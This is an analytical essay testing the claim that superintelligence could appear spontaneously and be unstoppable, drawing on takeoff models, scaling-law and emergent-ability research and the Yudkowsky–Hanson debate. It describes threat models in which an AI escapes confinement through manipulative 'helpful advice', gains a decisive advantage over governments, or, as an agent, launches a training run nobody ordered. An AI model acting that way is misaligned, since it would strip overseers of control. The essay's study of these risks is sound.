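# Could a superintelligence appear spontaneously and become unstoppable? The claim compared with models of AI takeoff

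## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

Superintelligence means an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Mathematicians, philosophers and novelists have written about it since the mid-twentieth century. One common fear is that such an AI will appear spontaneously and that nobody will then be able to stop it. People who find this fear silly often describe it the same way.

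The fear combines three claims, about arrival, growth and control. The first is that superintelligence will arrive without anyone planning or foreseeing it. The second is that once AI reaches roughly human level, its abilities will grow too fast for people to keep up. The third is that no person, company or state will be able to stop it. Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, a company could build a superintelligence slowly and in full view and still lose control of it, or one could arrive overnight but shut down when told to.

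Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. They most often propose that a fast takeoff would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion occurs if AI-driven research compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

### Where the idea comes from

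The picture of a machine that wakes up comes from fiction. In Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein", from the 1960s, engineers link the world's telephone exchanges by satellite and the network comes alive. In the *Terminator* films, a defence computer called Skynet becomes self-aware, and its operators try too late to switch it off. Even in these stories, people built the hardware, and only its awakening was unplanned.

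The scholarly argument started with I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, suggested that a machine would probably go from being man's inferior to being his superior once it could do its own programming. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, spelled out the steps. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, then a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate it, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Science would then develop "explosively", by which he meant far faster than ever before, and he guessed that this would happen in 1978.

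*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the next version of the claim, which is widely quoted. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better ones, and that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that many people have since disputed that conclusion.

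In Good's account, people have to build the machine deliberately. He wrote that it would not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small". He estimated that, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating a whole man might cost a hundred billion dollars, far more than he expected anyone to put up. He also treated control as possible. In 1962 he wanted a single such "oracle" under the control of the United Nations. In 1965 he called the machine the last invention man need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not say how likely it was to meet that condition.

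Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, brought the idea much closer to the popular fear. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that a person using one counts as superhumanly intelligent;
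- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge expected the event to surprise people, perhaps even the researchers involved. He imagined them protesting that their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been tweaking parameters. An "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" would follow, perhaps within a month or two, or even a day or two. He based his dates on the steady growth of computer hardware and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also said it might never come, because progress would level off if nobody could automate the design work behind ever more complex hardware.

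In *World Wide Brain* (2002), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought the internet would inevitably evolve into a "global Web mind" that surpasses human capabilities. But in *Creating Internet Intelligence*, he wrote that the technical community must first understand how a network of mind emerges from a network of computers, and that the resulting system would gradually become part of human affairs.

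In *Superintelligence*, the book that most later arguments refer to, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) called the idea of the internet waking up "seemingly more fanciful", though "at least conceivable". He pictured a web that already has the computing power and everything else needed for explosive growth except one crucial ingredient, and that takes off when the ingredient is added. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom saw networks and organisations as already improving gradually, but thought the path to AI itself was less clear and might be discontinuous. So his worry about suddenness mainly concerns deliberate attempts to build AI.

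### Three meanings of "spontaneous" and two of "unstoppable"

In the strictest sense, a spontaneous superintelligence is *unbuilt*, meaning that nobody built it. It forms in a network or other machinery that people set up for other purposes.

In a weaker sense of "spontaneously", a superintelligence's arrival is *unforeseen* even though people built the system on purpose. For example, a company trains a system expecting a moderate improvement and gets abilities it did not foresee. Vinge's researchers tweaking parameters are in this position.

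In the third sense, the arrival is *unannounced*, meaning that it seems to come from nowhere to people outside the company developing the system. Staff watch the system improve for months and know roughly what is coming, while everyone else learns of it on the day of an announcement or an accident.

Each possibility calls for different evidence. Whether a superintelligence could plausibly arise without being built depends on what a capable AI needs in order to exist. For an unforeseen one, the useful evidence is how well developers predict a new model's abilities from earlier and smaller models. For an unannounced one, it is the delay between when a laboratory knows something and when it discloses it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, notes that laboratories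 keep the most informative data on AI's role in AI research private. It also describes the case that worries some researchers most, in which ability accelerates inside a laboratory well before the wider economy changes. Outsiders would see little until the company decided to deploy.

"Unstoppable" is ambiguous too. It can mean that nobody could stop the system, because it has outwitted the people controlling it, spread beyond their reach, or gained what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, including governments. It can also describe a system that would be better called "unstopped", because people could switch it off, cut its funding or use the law against it, but don't. They leave it alone because a competitor is close behind, the system earns money, or nobody has noticed a reason to act.

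Vinge argued both that people could not contain a superintelligence and that they would not stop developing one. He called confinement "intrinsically impractical", since a mind that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it would in time find some piece of helpful advice that incidentally set it free. He also argued that governments would keep developing the technology even if they were in deadly fear of it, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage and a ban merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. A treaty or a change of ownership could answer the argument about competition but would do nothing against a machine that had already escaped.

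### What has to be in place before a model exists

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a huge number of adjustable settings, called parameters. Making one takes data, chips, a training run, staff and a lot of money.

A developer first gathers text, computer code, images and other material from the web, books and licensed collections, along with examples produced by people or older models. It then secures thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that draw power on an industrial scale. The model starts with random parameters and can do nothing. During the training run, software shows the model a stretch of text, has it assign probabilities to what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The run repeats this over a vast quantity of text for weeks or months. In further rounds,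 the developer rewards answers that graders prefer, code that works or mathematics that is correct. I. J. Good expected something similar in 1965, when he predicted artificial neural circuitry that would learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement. Engineers keep the run going, fix it when hardware fails, test the resulting model and connect it to tools. Running the model for users then requires more chips.

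According to Sarma and colleagues, the computing power used for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, or between 1,000 and almost 8,000 times every five years. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. By comparison, the largest single project of the 1980s AI boom, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge named Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. The report also cites an estimate that language models will have used up the stock of high-quality public human text between 2026 and 2032, although developers may be able to substitute text that models generate.

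These requirements are strong reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could appear without anyone building it. The internet has plenty of computers, but its routers forward packets and its servers run programs their owners installed. Nothing in that traffic adjusts billions of parameters to reduce a measured error. A modern version of the waking network would have to consist of AI agents that companies had already trained, interacting in ways nobody planned. Even if nobody foresaw the resulting superintelligence, its manufacturers would be known.

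The same facts do not rule out the unforeseen kind. Developers choose the data, the size of the model and what to reward, but they do not write its abilities line by line. They find out what a model can do by testing it. Making a model and running many copies of it is expensive, but copying the finished parameters costs very little, so knowing the obstacles to building a first superintelligence helps us much less in judging how hard it would be to contain.

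### Takeoff speed and arrival date

Much public argument about AI concerns timelines, meaning when human-level AI or superintelligence will arrive. Bostrom's early essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, for example, compares an estimate of the brain's computing capacity with the growth of processor speed, which would increase a thousandfold in ten years if it doubled every twelve months. This kind of calculation estimates when powerful enough hardware will exist, but not how fast AI would advance after that.

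For that speed Bostrom's book offers clock times, measured from human-level AI to superintelligence:

| Takeoff | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Slow | Decades to centuries |
| Moderate | Months to years |
| Fast | Minutes to days |

The bands have gaps (a takeoff of three weeks fits none of them), but they sort the cases by what people would have time to do. Decades leave time for new institutions and several rounds of trial and error. Months might be enough to pass emergency laws. In a takeoff lasting minutes, people outside the system could do only what they had prepared beforehand.

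Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not exclude a slow one. His reasoning, as the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, starts from a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Bostrom expected the effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because success would attract money and people, and later because the AI would do most of the work of improving itself. He calls the point where this happens the crossover. He expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall. The guide concludes that the argument does not hold as the chapter presents it, and that its weakest step is the one from human-level AI to the crossover within minutes to years.

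Human-level AI could arrive early or late, and the takeoff to superintelligence could be fast or slow in either case. If developers reach human-level AI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2050, people have twenty-two years to respond. If human-level AI arrives in 2075 and superintelligence follows later that week, people have only a few days, even though human-level AI arrived forty-seven years later than in the first case. Saying "it is decades away" therefore doesn't indicate how much warning there will be.

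People do hold these mixed positions. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has very early dates, but Sarma and colleagues observe that it may be consistent with a gradual takeoff, since reaching human-level AI soon does not imply that progress after it will be discontinuous. In 2014, Bostrom relied on experts who tended to expect human-level AI around mid-century, but he thought the step after it would probably be quick. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* accepts that superhuman AI is quite likely, even if it takes a century, but argues against a fast takeoff.

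Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, measures takeoff by economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even this slow takeoff would be far faster than any economic growth in history. A three-year passage from human-level AI to superintelligence would be moderate on Bostrom's scale and could be slow on Christiano's. The two measures no longer track each other if AI abilities leap inside a laboratory while the economy has barely changed, as in the unannounced arrival that the claim describes.

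### Who asserts the full claim

Critics usually present the fear of a superhuman AI takeover as something other people believe, so their descriptions are best read alongside what those people wrote. The technology writer Kevin Kelly published the best-known list of the assumptions behind this fear in 2017, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He named Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Max Tegmark, Sam Harris and Bill Gates among those who took such a takeover seriously, and identified five assumptions: that AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate; that we will make it into a general-purpose intelligence like our own; that we can make human intelligence in silicon; that intelligence can expand without limit; and that an exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

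None of Kelly's five assumptions involves AI appearing without being built, and two of them refer to AI that "we" make. The idea that it could simply appear comes up only at the end of the essay, where Kelly compares believers to the cargo cults of Micronesia and says they expect a superhuman AI "to appear at any moment". This is his simile for their state of mind, and he quotes nobody who says it.

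Some items on the list describe their targets' views more accurately than others. Vinge did rely on exponential growth in hardware. But when Kelly asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence of exponential AI, Kurzweil replied that ability rises level by level, and that each level takes exponentially more computation and complexity. In 2017 Kelly could find no measure on which the output of AI was doubling at regular intervals. METR, a group that tests AI systems, has since found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

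"Without limit" is stronger than the argument requires. The explosions Good and Bostrom describe both require machines to be able to go well beyond human ability, but not infinitely far. Good thought it "odds on" that machines have no ceiling, but the ceiling he had in mind was a modest one, under which machines would write music and poetry that gifted humans would find uninspired. He came close to saying that machines would solve most of our problems when he predicted giant strides in medicine every month. The fear does not depend on that prediction, since a machine could be dangerous without solving any of our problems.

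Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a Stanford course on AI's social and economic impact, gives a more recent description in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026). He attributes to "doomers" the view that chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude are nearing a sharp transition to runaway superintelligence, after which they may escape control, adopt goals of their own and possibly wipe out humanity. He says this view rests on three claims: that intelligence is measurable, that systems will soon improve themselves without limit, and that they will "spontaneously" develop their own goals. Kaplan uses "spontaneously" to describe how the goals arise, not how the superintelligence does, so even a superintelligence that its makers had planned could be spontaneous in his sense. He also grants that AI systems could improve themselves step by step, and objects only to the idea that this process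 becomes runaway.

Vinge comes closest to the full claim. He listed a computer network waking up as one of four routes to superintelligence, expected its arrival to be a surprise, predicted a runaway, and denied that anyone could prevent or confine it. He also set out conditions under which none of this would happen. Safety researchers after him claim less. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes Bostrom and Yudkowsky as arguing for the *possibility* of a fast leap, each using hypothetical scenarios in which an AI quickly comes to dominate humanity. Yudkowsky treats the growth rates behind an intelligence explosion as an open problem.

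Kaplan was answering Andrea Miotti, who had called in the same magazine for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. According to Kaplan, Miotti would enforce the ban by searching satellite images and other intelligence for large data centres under construction. Kaplan thinks this is unworkable because data centres have many uses. The plan makes sense only if building a superintelligence takes a large, visible industrial effort that governments could choose to halt, which conflicts with the belief that superintelligence will come from nowhere and that nobody can prevent it.

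## Whether abilities can appear in training without anyone planning them

A satellite photograph of a new data centre may suggest that someone plans to train a large model there, but it doesn't show what the model will be able to do. Even the company building the model often doesn't know in detail. Developers can forecast quite precisely how well a new model will predict text on average, but they are much worse at forecasting which tasks it will master.

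### Why the average is easier to predict than the tasks

A language model's loss is the average penalty for its errors in predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The penalty is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters and data. Researchers call this curve a scaling law, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give its most widely used form:

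loss = ε + ζ / p^ι + η / d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of data, and ε is the loss that remains however large p and d get. Researchers estimate the constants from small training runs, then calculate the loss of a large run before paying for it. The method can fail if they try too few combinations of training settings at each model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. They could see no law when they tried only four combinations at each size, but got an accurate one with 256.

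A model's overall loss is an average across all the text it predicts, so it can follow the expected curve even while the model gains an important ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from guessing among ten digits to getting every answer right. The loss on those tokens falls from about 2.3 to zero, but the overall loss falls by only 0.00023. A developer could therefore predict the overall loss correctly to three decimal places and still miss the model learning arithmetic.

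Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks on which other researchers had tested models of different sizes. On 18 of them, or 39%, scores improved predictably with scale. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret. Predictability also depended on the experimental set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one team's models improved predictably and another team's did not, although the two teams had used some of the same training data. Lourie, Hu and Cho are describing current practice, and they think better techniques may remove some of the difficulty.

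Forecasters do better when they predict only the best score that anyone will get from a given amount of computation. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models to draw a curve near the top of the scores at each level of training computation. They fitted the curve to older models and checked it against newer ones. Its error was under 2% on four of six benchmarks, but newer models kept beating it on hard mathematics problems. The method also needs a benchmark and many earlier results on it, so it can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to measure.

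### Emergent abilities and the scoring dispute

The contrast between smooth loss and jumpy tasks became a famous dispute in 2022. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of tasks on which models did no better than chance up to some size and much better beyond it. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, which means that nobody could predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Some of their examples:

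| Ability | Model | Parameters | Arithmetic operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions designed to invite false answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

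Some experts had already misjudged the last of these. Even the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was at fault. Google then trained PaLM, a much larger model, without the changes they had suggested, and it did better than chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. If an answer has L parts, and a grader gives credit only when every part is right, then

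chance that the whole answer is right ≈ (chance that each part is right)^L

They assume that errors in different parts are independent, which they admit is not true, though the results come out close. For a task with ten steps the formula gives:

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 11 percentage points to the score on the whole task. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds another 49. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a long flat line followed by a sharp rise on a chart of whole-task scores.

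Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they required the exact answer, ability seemed to jump as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many digits would need changing, it improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. This fits the table, since a model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually get zero on a test of a hundred. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and one giving all-or-nothing marks on multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

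So some of the surprise was avoidable, but the change could still have been sudden. A proof with nine valid steps and one invalid step is not a proof. For anyone who needs the whole task done correctly, the move from 11% to 60% is a sudden improvement, even if a score that gives partial credit rises gradually. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute depends on what counts as mastering a task as well as on the mathematics of the score.

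Scoring with partial credit helps warn of sudden jumps in ability. Someone who has measured a model's success on each step, and knows how many steps a task needs, can predict the jump, but they have to pick the right task in advance. Wei and colleagues checked the loss on six of their emergent tasks and found it improving while the scores were still flat. They pointed out that this neither explained the jumps nor let them predict the model size at which the next one would occur.

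### What later work found

Several studies have since looked for jumps that remain under fairer scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, including one that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. Performance still rose sharply only after the loss had dropped below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a threshold that comes from the network's design, since a network with too few layers cannot solve a particular retrieval problem under any scoring method.

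Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that luck plays a large part in whether a network acquires an ability. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, repeating the training hundreds of times with different random seeds, which set the network's starting parameters and the order of its data. At many network sizes, the runs split into a group that could handle the longer sums and a group that mostly couldn't, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks got bigger. A researcher who trained only one network at each size, as almost everyone does, might see a smooth rise or a sudden jump depending on the seed.

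They saw the same split in a real language model with half a billion parameters, after resetting its top layers in 80 different ways and training it further on a mixture that included exam questions. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy. But the skill that separated the groups was basic, as the models that failed had mostly not learned to answer in multiple-choice format. A model three times the size learned this in every run.

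Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined what changed inside networks as they gained new abilities. They used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained ten times with different random seeds. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all those with at least 160 million parameters did. In a run that succeeded, the probability of the right answer stayed tiny for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

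The jump came from a change in attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to use. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared there too. This showed that the change was real and which parts of the network had produced it.

These results suggest that both original positions are too simple. Scoring rules exaggerate many jumps, but individual skills also appear abruptly, at times that depend partly on chance. The evidence covers one skill at a time and comes mostly from models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, because training a leading model eighty times would be too expensive. A large model learns many skills at different moments, which is probably why its average loss falls smoothly. For a superintelligence to appear this way, many skills would have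 to appear together, or one skill would have to make most of the others possible. None of these experiments found anything like that.

Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, gives an idea of how large a surprise in a model's abilities can be. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model turns a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously.

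Nobody had specifically trained the model to have this important ability. But Mythos Preview was also deliberately made larger, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that its size alone should have put it above the trend. Anthropic knew about the skill before release and restricted access because of it. Seven months is enough to catch software companies unprepared, but such a jump falls far short of a machine that beats people at everything. This case does not settle whether a new method could cause a bigger jump than the extra size did.

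### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported another kind of sudden change, which they called grokking. They repeatedly trained small networks on the same set of problems, such as sums in clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network soon got every training example right but failed on sums left out of the training set, because it had memorised the answers. Its score on those other sums stayed low for a long time, then rose steeply until it was nearly perfect.

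Grokking is a real change in what the network can do. The network goes from working like a lookup table to applying a rule that covers new cases. A researcher who stopped training during the plateau would have underestimated what further training could achieve.

Large language models learn under different conditions. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that most of them go through their training text only about once, so they don't spend a long time training on examples they have already memorised. Their data is also a mix of text from across the web, with repeats and errors, and people expect them to handle many kinds of tasks rather than one well-defined problem.

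Something similar can still happen on a small scale. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, tested models on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and tracked when the models had seen the relevant phrases in training. For five kinds of grammatical rule, the ability to generalise appeared well after the models had seen those phrases. A model can therefore have seen everything it needs for a skill some time before any test detects the skill, which is a good reason to keep testing during a training run. The result is weak evidence that a large model could reach superintelligence through grokking, because the abilities that appeared late were grammatical.

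### Grown, not crafted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI is "grown, not crafted". Soares explained in an interview with Yascha Mounk that the makers of ordinary software can usually trace a fault to something they wrote, understand it and fix it, but that there is no such line of code to find when a trained model misbehaves. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers do not know what they will get, and that people should not build a superintelligence this way.

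Many people who build these systems accept the description. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the work to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI companies don't know exactly how their models think or what they can do when working autonomously with other agents.

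However, the argument confuses not knowing how something works with not knowing what it will do. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) quotes the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg making the gardening comparison: "Put a tomato seed into the ground and you get a tomato plant." His point was that the gardener has no idea how the plant works. But the gardener does know that it will be a tomato plant. Drug companies are in a similar position with many medicines, and they run trials to find out what the medicines do.

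Yudkowsky and Soares have a fair answer to this, which is that gardeners rely on thousands of years of experience with tomatoes, whereas the largest model in the world is always the first of its size. Experience with smaller models is the best guide available, but a patchy one, as the 18 tasks out of 46 suggest. The argument supports the view that developers will keep getting abilities they did not plan, and will sometimes find out late, but it gives no estimate of how big the surprises will be.

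It also doesn't suggest that a model could appear unplanned. Developers still have to build it deliberately, at great cost, and someone has to start the training run. Lourie, Cho and colleagues note that experiments now cost developers more than the final training run does, so a large part of the budget goes on finding out what works beforehand.

### Could a network wake up by itself?

Vinge suggested that a large computer network might "wake up" as a superintelligence, which would have to form without anyone training it. A mind that formed this way on the internet would still need some equivalent of the training process and enough computing power to run it.

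Raw computing power is easier to find than a system that can use it for training. PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations before it could tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. A million home computers, each managing a trillion useful operations a second, could do that much arithmetic in about 29 days, and the internet has far more than a million machines. But they would all have to work on the same calculation and keep exchanging results. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, and at two bytes each, sending one complete set of adjustments over a 100-megabit connection would take about a day. Training needs a vast number of adjustments. Engineers can reduce this traffic, but somebody has to design the system to do it.

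A training signal is harder to find. Internet traffic contains plenty of feedback. For example, routers slow down when lines are congested, and advertising systems learn which links people click. But each of these signals improves only the narrow function it was designed for. None rewards the network as a whole for understanding anything, and no mechanism would carry such a reward back to the millions of separately owned programs that would have to change. Adding more machines and connections doesn't supply the reward or the mechanism. The abilities Wei and colleagues describe emerged with scale in models that were already being trained, which is no evidence that scale alone would produce them in untrained machines.

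Evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, but it did have a signal, because some organisms left more offspring than others. It also had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms. Computer viruses copy themselves too, and the ones that spread best become common. But they normally copy themselves exactly, and a random change to a working program usually breaks it, so selection has very few working variants to act on. Their improvements come almost entirely from the people, and now the AI systems, that rewrite them.

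A trained AI agent with a bank account and access to rented chips could, in principle, supply what the network lacks by choosing data, setting a reward and starting a training run that no person had ordered. This is the most realistic way a superintelligence could arise without anyone meaning to build it, though the training would still use chips in a data centre whose owner charges someone for them.

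## Whether one discovery could produce a sudden jump

Today's methods require a data centre to train a leading model, but a better method might need much less. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows a general intelligence to be small and use little power. If a few researchers found such a method, they could deliberately build an AI on ordinary hardware without realising that it would become superintelligent. This is a better argument for a surprise arrival than the idea of a network becoming superintelligent by itself, and people were debating it long before large language models existed.

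### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question with the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel mentions in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) that the trading firm Jane Street hosted a live debate between them in 2011 and planned a new panel on the subject for October 2026.

Yudkowsky thought that intelligence rests on a fairly small number of deep insights, and that a team with enough of them could write a program capable of recursive self-improvement. He expected such a program to soon put a single project far ahead of the rest of the world. People came to call this scenario "foom".

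Yudkowsky compared it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. They stacked uranium and graphite layer by layer, and little happened until each splitting atom set off, on average, slightly more than one other. After that the reaction grew exponentially. Steady work can therefore have a sudden result. But Fermi had calculated roughly which layer would start the reaction, and he had control rods ready. Yudkowsky worries that AI developers are making their systems more capable without a theory like Fermi's to predict when a jump would happen.

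Hanson replied that most useful innovations are small, numerous and spread across many firms. He argued that a capable AI would need a huge stock of knowledge as well as a good design, and that no small team could produce all of that knowledge alone. A firm with a lead in one area would still have to buy, copy or license the rest, so gains would spread through the economy. Hanson did expect dramatic growth. He noted that farming and then industry had each greatly sped up the world economy, and he thought another such step might make it double within weeks. But he rejected the idea that one project would get all the benefit.

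Hanson was more accurate about who would build advanced AI. Several large companies make the leading models, they are usually months apart, and their models draw on a vast amount of human writing. Yudkowsky was more accurate about generality, since one fairly simple design handles translation, programming and mathematics without separate machinery for each. We can't infer from either result what a new method would do. The popular form of Yudkowsky's idea also includes extreme speed. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* describes it as a leap from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's within hours or days, and gives this a small probability.

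### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky relied heavily on an argument from evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, which is a short time for evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. Yet humans have built spacecraft and landed on the moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks to fish for termites. If a modest change in a brain can make such a large difference, a modest change to an AI might too.

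Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, answered that natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, and for most of the history of apes, a talent for technology hardly helped with that. Many easy improvements in that talent therefore went unused. When conditions changed and cleverness began to help our ancestors leave more offspring, they could gain those improvements quickly. AI developers, by contrast, constantly test for usefulness and take each easy gain as soon as they find it, so no such backlog should build up.

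This answer is good for abilities that developers measure but weaker for those they don't. A model's unplanned skill at attacking software suggests that some gains go unnoticed for a while.

The ape comparison also mixes up the evolution of the brain with the accumulation of knowledge. People with brains much like ours lived for a few hundred thousand years before anyone built a rocket, and for most of that time they made stone tools. Much of the difference between a termite stick and a moon landing comes from language and from knowledge that people passed on and added to. Language models get much of that knowledge from their training text, so an AI that reached human level is unlikely to get the same boost again. The comparison shows that a brain which evolved on the savannah can learn physics without a redesign, but not that the first brain able to do so appeared suddenly.

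### A brain in a basement

As language models improved year after year in large companies, many AI safety researchers dropped the idea of a sudden leap by a small group. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, still thinks such a leap is likely. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever their makers add to them. He expects somebody to find a different learning algorithm, close to the one the brain uses, and superintelligence to follow quickly.

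His main evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he believes that it starts out nearly blank and learns almost everything. The instructions for building it have to fit into the human genome, which is small. Nobody knows how it works. So at least one powerful learning algorithm exists that researchers have not found, and Byrnes thinks its core is fairly simple. His estimates are:

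| Question | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| When will someone find the new method? | Probably in 5 to 25 years |
| What hardware could train a human-level AI? | About one consumer gaming chip |
| How much work separates the first impressive results from superintelligence? | 0 to 30 person-years |
| How long will that take? | 0 to 2 years |
| How many groups could then build one? | Tens of thousands |

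Byrnes puts the computation at less than a thousandth of what developers were using to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish in a little over three weeks at full speed. Byrnes's figure depends on his opinions about which calculations the brain performs, and other people's estimates are higher. A reader commenting on *Foom and doom 1* estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, 15 times as many. But renting chips for that much work cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the reader expected the price to fall to $30,000 within five years. If either estimate is roughly right, thousands of organisations could afford the training.

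Byrnes expects the last stage to be short because the two kinds of AI would learn differently. A language model gets most of its ability from imitating human text. This makes it useful early, but he thinks it also holds the model near the level of existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. He compares it with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to a skilled person's level is hard, but improving it further takes little except more training.

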